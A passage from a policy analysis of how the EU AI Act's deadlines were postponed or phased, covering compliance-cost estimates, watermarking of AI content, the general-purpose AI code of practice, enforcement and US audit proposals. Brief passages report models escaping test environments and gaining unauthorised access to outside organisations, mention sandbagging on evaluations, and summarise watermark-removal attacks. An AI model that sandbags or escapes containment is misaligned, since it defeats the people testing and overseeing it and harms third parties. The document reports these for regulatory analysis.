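| Companies that gave no figure | Average increase | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | 34 per cent | €68–204 million |
| Assume 20 per cent each | 42 per cent | €84–252 million |
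| Leave out | 57 per cent | €113–340 million |

Counting the companies that gave no figure as zero makes the saving look smaller, so the staff did not inflate the estimate at this step. The answers are still a weak basis for a number in a legislative proposal. If there were 15 answers and one company in the top group had given no figure instead, the average would fall to about 29 per cent and the upper estimate would fall by €32 million a year.

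Other parts of the calculation probably push the figure up. The baseline is a maximum from a study of the original 2021 proposal, which legislators later changed. The companies that answered will have to comply with the rules, and in September 2025 they knew that a delay was under discussion. Their estimates may have been honest and careful, but nobody checked them against actual spending. The staff wrote that no reliable calculations of compliance costs existed, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

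The saving also depends on the standards being ready when the rules start. If they aren't ready in December 2027, the delay will only have postponed the extra cost. The figure is also annual. Over a sixteen-month delay, the total saving would be €91 million to €272 million, which is a slight overestimate because the rules for Annex I systems were delayed by only twelve months.

The 2021 study estimated that compliance would cost a company at most about €10,000 if it followed standard business procedures, so a 34 per cent increase would add up to about €3,400. The true cost for a small developer may be much higher, especially if it has to hire lawyers or rebuild its product. But the Commission's own numbers support a claim that compliance is more expensive, not that it was impossible.

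### The cost of later protection

The Commission did not quantify the harm of protecting people later. Its staff acknowledged that the new timeline could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, and called this delay "proportionate". They weighed it against the risk that applying the rules on the original date would be unworkable in practice or extremely costly, and would therefore restrict the freedom to conduct a business.

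That comparison assumes the strongest form of the readiness claim, but elsewhere in the same document the staff wrote that standards are voluntary and that companies can comply without them. The case for calling a delay proportionate is weaker if the alternative was higher costs of the size the staff estimated than if it was a law no one could follow. In the explanatory memorandum, published on the same day, the Commission wrote that it did not expect the proposal to change the Act's impact on fundamental rights, because the systems it covers and the requirements stay the same. But if the protections start later, people lose the protection they would have had in the meantime.

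Harm of this kind is difficult to express in euros. The Commission would have needed to know how many people high-risk systems are used to judge each year, how many of them are treated unfairly, and how much of that the rules would prevent. Still, a rough count of the systems and people affected would have helped. Its staff did calculate that companies would save a total of €148,500 a year if they no longer had to register certain exempt systems.

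The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticised the Commission for presenting a calculation of savings as an analysis of costs and benefits. The Berlin think tank wrote that the Commission could have considered what risk the delay posed to individuals. It also wrote that Commission staff had left out a cost to business, because companies that had already spent money preparing for August 2026 might have to spend more to adapt to the new timetable. If the EU often moves its deadlines at the last moment, companies have reason to wait and see next time.

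### Systems already on the market

For some systems, the postponement is more than a delay, because it also moved the cut-off dates for exempting high-risk systems already on the market. This exemption was in the original law, in Article 111(2). Under recital 39 of the amendment, one unit lawfully sold before the cut-off exempts its whole type and model.

If a company sells the first copy of a tool that ranks job applicants in November 2027, it does so just before the rules for hiring tools begin on 2 December. It may then keep selling the same tool to new employers in 2028, 2030 or later without the risk management, data quality checks, logging or conformity assessment that the Act requires. A competitor that first sells a similar tool in January 2028 must meet all of these requirements. Under the original dates, the first company would also have had to comply, because its first sale came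 fifteen months after the August 2026 cut-off.

The exemption also covers employers that use the tool, so they are exempt from the Act's duties for users of high-risk systems, such as assigning trained staff to oversee the tool. An applicant whom the tool ranks unfairly in 2029 would still have rights under other laws, including data protection law, but not under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission is wrong to describe the benefits as delayed for that applicant, who may never receive them.

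The exemption has two limits. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a version of the tool made for a city's personnel office would get less than three years. The exemption also ends when the provider makes a significant change to the design after the cut-off, so it may be short for tools that their makers keep improving. It is not yet clear whether a provider can retrain the model on new data without losing the exemption. The Commission has promised guidelines on "substantial modification", a related idea in the Act, but until there is a clear answer, the article gives providers a reason to leave a system as it is, even when an update might make it fairer.

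The case for such an exemption is that companies shouldn't have to rebuild products they designed before the rules existed. Several businesses raised this concern about retroactive duties in the consultation. The argument is reasonable for systems from 2024 or earlier, but much weaker for a tool launched in November 2027, more than three years after the Act entered into force.

### Reactions to the postponement

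On 20 January 2026, the proposal received a joint opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. According to Niestadt, the two bodies supported the general aim of solving problems in applying the Act, but opposed ending the registration duty for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk and weakening the duty to train staff in AI. They also wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias. The Jacques Delors Centre adds that they were concerned about how the later dates could affect fundamental rights.

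Civil society groups were more hostile. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, campaigners and trade unions asked it to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that the proposal went far beyond targeted changes and listed the delay among its concerns. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the package an "unprecedented attack on digital rights". Many of these objections were to the whole package rather than to the claim about standards. Still, the groups had a point about the combination, because the late standards explain a later start but not why the Commission also wanted to end a registration duty that needs no standard.

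The opponents had more success with such duties than with the dates. Parliament and the Council both restored a simplified registration duty in their negotiating positions, and the final law allows the use of sensitive data against bias only where "strictly necessary". The legislators also kept a weaker duty on companies to support AI literacy among their staff. But they gave the high-risk rules the latest start dates the Commission had proposed.

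Industry also won changes that had little to do with readiness, since a machine maker would have wanted them even if every standard had arrived on time. In March 2026 several business organisations asked legislators to regulate AI in products through the laws for those products, to avoid overlapping duties. The final law does this for machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give the same protection, so that companies can skip the matching parts of the AI Act.

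Most business groups welcomed the proposal, and some independent experts thought the extra time was fair. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, called the longer timeline reasonable. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, backed linking the dates to the standards. The law firm Freshfields described the original August 2026 date as difficult in practice because the standards would not have been ready.

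Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* in July that industry found the wider simplification programme too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo made a different criticism in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo thinks the AI Act asks too much of companies, and wrote that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo sees the real problems in the Act's design. The same standards must serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may be almost useless in another. Notified bodies that can check a product under several laws at once are scarce, and the responsibilities of the various authorities are still unclear. A provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack it when the new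 date comes.

Raposo is right that a later date does not fix a standard that is too general or a duty that is too vague. The argument is less convincing for standards that are merely unfinished, because more time helps with drafting. The Commission cited the first of these standards in the Official Journal six weeks after the article appeared. More time helps with the shortage of assessors only if member states use it to set up their authorities and designate assessors, and the new dates don't oblige them to do so any sooner. Their legal deadline for naming the authorities had already passed in August 2025.

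## Extra time for marking AI-generated content

The law that postponed the high-risk rules also gave some companies more time to meet a duty that has never depended on harmonised standards and requires no notified body. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, a provider whose system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. This should let a newsroom, for example, check whether an AI system made a suspicious clip. Providers that fail to comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing, and the European Commission describes a further narrow exemption for some output used between businesses or in industry.

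### What the feasibility clause already allows

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated output and make it detectable, without qualification. The marks and detectors must also be reliable, robust, effective and able to work across different companies' systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider can therefore defend a text watermark that disappears when someone rewrites the text, if no available watermark would have survived, but would find it much harder to defend marking nothing.

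In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission defined "technically feasible" as what a provider can implement with currently available technology, within its system's architecture and operating environment. The law firm Covington notes that the Commission treated this as an objective test, so a company can't cite a lack of resources to argue that marking is infeasible, though cost is a separate consideration.

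The clause deals with immature tools, but it doesn't help a company that could install a decent tool and hasn't had time. A grace period does help that company, though it does very little about immature tools unless they mature within the extra months.

### How the marks work

The simplest mark is signed metadata. The generator writes a statement into the file that AI made the content, then uses a private key to produce a digital signature that depends on both the statement and the content. Anyone can check the signature, and it no longer matches if someone edits either one. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, identifies C2PA as the only technology that fits the EU's requirements for signed metadata (IPTC, 2026). The label can be lost because it is stored alongside the content, not within it. A screenshot creates a new file without the label, and text copied into an email loses it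 too.

Software adds an invisible watermark by making changes to the pixels or sound wave that are too small for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. Developers spread the pattern across the whole image or recording so that a cropped piece still carries it, and they can train the detector on compressed and resized copies. A provider can add the watermark after the image is finished or build it into the model's generation step. Adding it afterward is easier to fit to an existing system because the model stays the same.

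Text is harder to watermark because the mark has to be hidden in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several plausible options. In one widely studied design, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary in half at each step, then makes the model more likely to choose tokens from one half. Someone with the key can repeat the splits and check what share of the tokens came from the favoured halves, which should be about 50 per cent in ordinary text.

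Suppose the nudge raises this to 65 per cent:

- In 200 tokens, the detector finds 130 favoured tokens where it expects 100. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so the count is 4.2 standard deviations too high. Unmarked text would reach it less than once in 50,000 tries.
- In 40 tokens, the detector finds 26 where it expects 20. Unmarked text does this about once in 25 tries, which is far too often to accuse a student of cheating.
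- If someone rewrites half of the 200 tokens, the rewritten half falls back to 50 per cent and the total drops to about 115. Unmarked text reaches that about once in 50 tries.

Real rewriting does more damage than the last example suggests. Each split depends on the preceding words, so changing one word can also spoil the count for the words after it.

Providers can also keep a record of what their systems produce. With logging, they store each output, or a code computed from it, and check texts submitted later against it. Fingerprinting does the same with a condensed description of an image or recording, which still matches after small changes. Neither method alters the content, so there is no mark to remove, but the provider has to keep and search a very large archive, which may reveal what users made.

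### How well the marks survive

Researchers who tried to remove image watermarks have mostly succeeded. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked seven schemes by altering the mix of fine and coarse detail in which an image watermark must be embedded. The attack required no access to the detector or knowledge of the scheme. Even the most resistant scheme was detected in only 43 per cent of the attacked images. Shamshad and colleagues (2025) won a watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, by removing 95.7 per cent of the marks with negligible damage to the images. The contest tested attacks both with and without knowledge of which watermark had been used.

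Results for sound and text are similar. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarking schemes against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings, and no scheme withstood them all. Han and colleagues (2025) tested the text version of SynthID, Google's watermark, and found that paraphrasing the text, or translating it into another language and back, made the mark much harder to detect. Their improved version raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed marks and false alarms, by 11.1 per cent on average, a useful gain that doesn't solve the problem.

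These tests show that, for now, a watermark can't stop someone determined to remove it. They are less relevant to the larger number of people who share AI images without trying to hide anything. In those cases, the watermark only has to survive ordinary cropping, compression and re-uploading, which developers design for. Most of the schemes in the image and audio tests were research designs with public code, and commercial ones may be stronger or weaker.

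The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that several marking techniques were "readily available" but that in most cases no single one met all four legal requirements. IPTC agrees that no current solution does. Marking tools are therefore immature, but providers did have some they could use.

Some large providers were already marking AI-generated content. Google DeepMind researchers reported in October 2025 that SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. By July 2026 Google was working on watermarking with companies including Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to its head of EU government affairs (Massin 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). OpenAI had been attaching C2PA metadata to its images since 2024. Smaller firms were further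 behind. A 2025 study by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig found adequate machine-readable marking in only about 38 per cent of 50 widely used image generators.

### The code of practice

The Commission launched the drafting of the code in September 2025, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Six independent experts led the work and published a first draft on 17 December that already proposed several layers of marking, as the law firm Cooley explained in *EU AI Act* (2025). The final text followed on 10 June 2026, 53 days before the duty began.

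Bontcheva and colleagues dealt with immature tools by combining them and by asking less where the technology is weak:

- Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs need at least two marks, signed metadata and an invisible watermark.
- Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. The watermark is still compulsory above 200 tokens, although the experts accepted that it may be less reliable there than in very long text.
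- Providers must offer a free way to check for their marks. They may restrict the check for plain text to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because a member of the public could be misled by a weak result.
- Logging and fingerprinting are optional, and neither is enough alone. Software that guesses from the content whether AI made it, without looking for a mark, is optional too, because the experts judged it too immature.

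The experts also postponed one requirement inside the code. IPTC explains that a fact-checker currently has to upload an image to each provider's checking tool in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for instance by adding a readable signpost that shows which detector to use or by building a shared detector. Outside signed metadata, nobody had yet developed standards for making detectors work together. The experts delayed only the part that needed those standards, and the rest of the code applied from the start.

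The code's weak point is verification. Bontcheva and colleagues set no maximum error rate, and providers test their marks against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Authorities can request the documentation and review these tests, but they have no common standard for deciding whether a watermark is as robust as the state of the art allows.

The code is voluntary and has less legal force than a harmonised standard, since following it creates no presumption of conformity. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate for demonstrating compliance. The European Commission warns that a company that chooses another method must convince each national authority separately. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories of the section on marking include Anthropic, Google,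 Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and Elon Musk's xAI are not on the Commission's list.

The experts took about nine months to write a usable code, while JTC 21 had not finished most of its standards after three years. The code was easier to write, because marking is a much narrower subject than the full set of high-risk requirements and a voluntary code can leave thresholds open. Still, EU legislators let the marking duty begin for new systems without any standard for watermarks, so they evidently did not think a missing standard always requires a delay.

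### Four months for systems already on the market

In November 2025 the Commission proposed six extra months, until 2 February 2027, for providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. Legislators cut this to four months, until 2 December 2026. Systems launched on or after 2 August got no extra time. Some early summaries omitted this difference. Hogan Lovells (2026), for example, described the entire watermarking duty for providers as postponed until December.

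The European Union legislators gave the official reason in recital 38 of the amending law, which says that providers needed time to adapt their practices "without disrupting the market". They did not mention missing standards or weak watermarks there, although two recitals later they gave late standards as a reason for the high-risk delay. Their decision to give new systems no extra time is consistent with this, because a system launched in August could not have complied if marking had been impossible. The four-month extension was also too short for anyone to expect a text watermark that survives paraphrasing.

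Adapting an existing system does take work. A provider has to protect its signing keys, add signing to every export option, insert the watermark without lowering quality, and run a public detection service. A small company building on someone else's model may have to wait until the model's developer supplies a watermark. A new product can include all this from the start, but changing an existing one may break something customers rely on.

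Legislators had a better argument for extra time that they left out of the recital, which was that the guidance was late. The code arrived less than two months before the duty began. The Commission published its final interpretation of Article 50, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), on 20 July, only thirteen days before. Industry groups had complained mainly about unclear terms. In a joint paper published by the software trade association BSA, they asked for an objective definition of "very short text" and for worked examples of when AI-assisted translations and summaries need a mark. The grace period gave providers of existing systems almost six months to work with the final code.

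However, late guidance does not explain why only existing systems got more time, since companies launching new ones in August received the same documents just as late. Companies had also known about the legal duty since 2024 and the layered approach since December 2025, so they were not starting from nothing.

The grace period was also unconditional. Google, which had marked billions of images, got the same four months as a start-up that had marked none. Legislators could have limited the extra time to small firms, to plain text, or to providers that showed a plan for adding the marks. The recital contains no estimate of how long the work takes, so it is hard to tell whether four months was generous or tight.

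The harm from the delay is modest but permanent. Most of the generators people used in the autumn of 2026 were already on the market in August, so the exception covered most new AI content for those four months. Providers can't add a watermark to unmarked copies already in circulation. But the exception ended on a fixed date for everyone, so a provider that rushed out a product in July gained four months at most. The exemption for older high-risk systems, by contrast, can last as long as the design stays the same.

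### California's delay

California also postponed a similar duty. SB 942, the state's AI Transparency Act of 2024, requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but again only to the extent technically feasible. Legislators avoided the hardest problem, marking text, by leaving text out of the requirement.

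In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 853, which moved the law's start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026, when the EU's marking duty was due to begin. The shared date suggests that legislators wanted to spare companies from preparing for two deadlines, a reason that doesn't depend on the tools being missing. AB 853 also extended the law to large online platforms from 2027 and to makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. Newsom did raise readiness in the signing message, reporting concerns about implementation and privacy and asking legislators to address technical feasibility in a follow-up law.

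California's seven-month extension applied to every covered provider, whether its system was old or new. The EU then moved its own date for existing systems, so the two deadlines no longer matched. Under AB 853's timetable, the provider of an established image generator with over a million users had to mark its output in California four months before the EU required it. This weakens the case that the largest companies, which sell in both places, needed until December to adapt their image, video and audio systems. The comparison doesn't apply to text, where they had no earlier deadline.

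## Rules for general-purpose AI that started on time, with fines later

EU legislators also had no standard for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but they let those rules begin on schedule. The AI Act's duties for developers of these models started on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. By October 2026 the Commission had still not asked anyone to write a standard for the models, according to the European Parliament.

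Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. The Act treats the most advanced models as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Their providers must also assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

| Date | Event |
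|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for a code of practice |
| 10 July 2025 | Independent experts publish the code |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission publishes guidelines on who is covered |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board find the code adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
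| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The code was published ten weeks late, leaving companies 23 days with the final text before the duties began. When 46 executives asked for a two-year pause of the Act in early July 2025, they could truthfully have said that the code had not been published.

Legislators had prepared for this in Article 56, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The article let the Commission write common rules itself if the experts had not finished their code by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. The Commission did not have to judge first whether a standard was on its way, as it does for high-risk AI.

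### What companies had instead of a standard

Thirteen unpaid experts wrote the code in a little over nine months. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024, and the experts published three drafts for comment. Unlike JTC 21, they did not need consensus, so they could keep a rule that many participants disliked. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts and so had better access than civil society groups.

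Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote the chapter on safety and security, which only providers of the most advanced models need. Before releasing a model, a company that signs the chapter has to go through these steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.
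2. Analyse each risk, which includes testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Compare the result with risk levels that the company has defined beforehand, and leave a safety margin.
4. Release the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise the company must add safeguards and repeat the steps.

Samwald and colleagues asked for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and described the conditions for a good one, but did not set a score or name a test that every model must pass. The testers should be as skilled at getting results out of the model as the people likely to misuse it, and should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The company also sends the AI Office a report with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see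 some of what the model did and don't have to rely on the company's summary.

The experts also planned for a shortage of assessors. Signatories normally need qualified outside evaluators as well as their own team. If a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, it may go ahead without them. It must then count the missing outside check as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of assessors therefore makes the company's decision harder to justify but does not change the rules' start date. The company still weighs the uncertainty itself, so a firm eager to release a model could give it very little weight.

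The Commission's guidelines dealt with the simpler problem that some companies did not know whether the Act covered them. They contain technical criteria for what counts as a general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, a company that makes only minor changes to someone else's model does not take on the developer's duties. They are not legally binding, but they will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

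### Why the code gives less certainty than a standard

Signing the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. Samwald and colleagues wrote on the code's second page that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company could therefore keep every commitment in the code and still have to defend itself if the AI Office decided that its model broke the law.

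Signing the code still has advantages. The Commission says it will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may consider those commitments when setting a fine. Under Article 55(2) (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*), companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. They may also get more requests for information. Providers can rely on the code in this way only until a harmonised standard is published, so legislators saw it as a temporary substitute.

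The phrase "state of the art" adds another uncertainty. A published standard has a fixed text, but what counts as state-of-the-art testing changes whenever researchers find a better method. An evaluation that was good enough in March may not be in October. This makes planning harder, but it also means the code does not tie companies to the methods of 2025.

### Is the science of testing too immature?

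The main argument against binding duties to test AI models is that nobody yet knows how to test them well. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one. The testers may have given the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. The model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. There is also no agreed way to convert a test score into a probability of real-world harm.

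Small choices in the test method can change the result. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of five. A test that allows a single attempt will record a success 20 per cent of the time, while a test that counts any success in five attempts will record one about 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Companies using either method could say they had tested for the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' published methods with the code, reports that at least one developer had used the five-attempt method in its published results for weapons-related risks by November 2025.

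Opponents conclude that a binding duty would either be empty, because any test satisfies it, or harmful, because it fixes a poor method in law and gives the public false confidence. Governments and lawmakers have made versions of this argument:

- In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed subjecting these models to "un-tested norms" in the AI Act. They proposed compulsory codes of conduct, which European standards could complement later.
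- In August 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, a state bill on the most powerful models, partly because it relied on testing guidance that did not exist yet. Newsom vetoed it, mainly for other reasons.

Many researchers who want more testing agree with the opponents that the science is immature. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, called in 2024 for a "science of evals" and warned against basing important decisions on such a young field. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, now sits on the European Commission's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office on evaluation methods. Samwald and colleagues likewise wrote that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". But they drew the opposite conclusion from the opponents, invoking the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully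 assessed with the available data.

The reply to the argument is that requiring companies to test and report helps create the testing methods. If every large developer must describe its tests to the same office, officials can compare them and ask why one company's are weaker. Outside evaluators get access to models they could not otherwise study. Companies also have a reason to pay for better methods, because the required level rises as the field improves.

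The evidence for this reply is thin so far. Companies send their full reports to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests got better after August 2025. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that companies could already do much of what the code asks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a study on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies for most of the safety measures in a draft of the code. This undermines the argument that the duties were impossible, but it also suggests that the methods first appeared without a legal duty, which supports those who think voluntary practice is enough.

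The argument that testing methods are immature is strongest against a duty to pass a particular test. Even with poor methods, a company can describe what it tested, admit what it could not measure and leave a wider safety margin, and EU legislators mostly asked for duties of this kind. Enforcement remains difficult, because officials will struggle to prove that a company's tests fell below a standard that the field has not settled.

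### The year without enforcement

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not list Meta, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, among the signatories.

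Meta publicly refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and the company cited legal uncertainties and measures that went beyond the Act, according to PPC Land. These objections were mostly to the code's content, and more time would not have resolved them. Meta was still bound by the Act's duties despite refusing to sign.

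Until August 2026 the AI Office could not compel companies to answer its questions. It received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discuss a company's risk assessments with its staff. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the year before then as time for providers to work with the Office on meeting the rules. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative.

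Several major developers still seemed slow to meet the transparency duties in January 2026, and their training-data disclosures remained vague, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Immature science doesn't explain this, because a developer needs no new method to list the main sources of its training data, and the Commission had supplied a template. Developers have other reasons to be vague, including lawsuits from copyright holders, and for a year they faced no penalty for it.

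The Commission was not ready either. In July 2025 it planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists to monitor the models until its own powers began, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before those powers began (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The procedural rules for inspecting models and imposing fines appeared in the Official Journal on 21 July 2026, twelve days before the Commission could use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people.

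So the year without fines partly covered for a regulator that was still hiring. Nobody had to postpone the companies' duties for that reason.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to the model's source code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and make the provider switch off logging that would track what they do. The Commission therefore does not have to accept a company's own results, which matters for the argument about immature tests.

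The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and such requests come before any formal investigation. Providers of the most advanced models got additional questions. Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have used the year to prepare.

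Two incidents in the summer put more pressure on the Office. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. If that is right, the duty to report serious incidents, in force for almost a year, gave officials no advance notice.

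However, it is unclear whether the duty applied. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers argue this exemption covers the incidents. The code, which both companies signed, is broader. It calls for assessing risks during development and for isolating models so that they can't copy themselves out. But it is voluntary, so the Commission would still have to show a breach of the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies in October. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's known steps up to early December 2026 were requests of this kind, and no fine had been reported.

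### South Korea's suspended fines

South Korea's duties also took effect before its penalties. Its AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its requirements include that companies tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on AI that could seriously affect people's lives or rights, and that developers of the largest models manage safety risks. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year, to give companies time to prepare and to limit confusion. The claim that companies need time to learn the rules is weaker than the claim that a standard or tool is missing, and a period without penalties addresses it well.

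EU legislators wrote the end of the penalty-free year into the Act, while the Korean ministry promised "at least" a year, so it can extend the period without asking the legislature. Korea's maximum fine is also lower, at 30 million won (about $20,000). That is too small to matter much to a large company even once fines begin, so the law's effect on such a company depends mostly on whether it wants to be seen complying.

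### Delaying the fine compared with delaying the duty

Starting the duty on time had an important advantage because it kept the cut-off for older models in place. A model released in October 2025 therefore had to comply at once. If legislators had moved the start to August 2026 and kept the two-year allowance for older models, the same model would have had until August 2028. The allowance also has a fixed end date, unlike the exemption for most older high-risk systems.

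The EU also learned more than it would have if it had postponed the rules. Developers had to notify the AI Office of their most advanced models, and officials spent a year discussing risk assessments with them. These notices and discussions probably helped the Office question more than 30 companies within three weeks of getting its powers, though there is no way to know how quickly it would have acted otherwise.

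Along with the fines, the EU delayed the power to demand information, which became binding only in August 2026. This was probably a mistake. A company may deserve time before it is fined for choosing the wrong test, but it needs much less time to answer a letter about which tests it ran. With that power in 2025, the AI Office could have asked about vague training summaries when they appeared, and would have had better evidence about which methods were immature.

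Starting the rules on time and delaying fines suits general-purpose AI because there are few developers, most of them have large legal and technical teams, and a single office supervises them. High-risk AI involves many more companies and 27 sets of national authorities. Delaying fines would also have done little for the provider of a biometric system that could not find a notified body to assess it. The approach could have worked for a tool that ranks job applicants, which doesn't need a notified body. The provider would have had to start keeping logs and testing for bias in August 2026, without risking a fine for choosing a threshold that a later standard contradicted.

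## Independent audits of AI developers in the United States

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, unless they search and find nobody suitable. Some US state legislators have wanted a stricter rule, under which an independent firm would audit every large AI developer each year. An auditor checks whether the company has done what the law or its own safety policy requires, and may use as evidence an evaluator's tests of what a model can do.

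Few people audit AI developers, and they have no agreed standard for the work. Opponents of audits can cite both problems, but these explain less of what happened to the audits than one might expect.

| Measure | Outside audits | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Yearly from January 2026 | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | Yearly from 2030 | A committee added the audits in July 2025 and legislators removed them by September |
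| New York, RAISE Act | In the bill as introduced | Legislators removed them before the bill passed in June 2025 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Became law in July 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year to check their compliance, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. No standard for such an audit existed, so the bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to set standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The first audits would have been due fifteen months after the governor's decision, so an opponent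 could fairly have said that the auditors and their standards wouldn't be ready.

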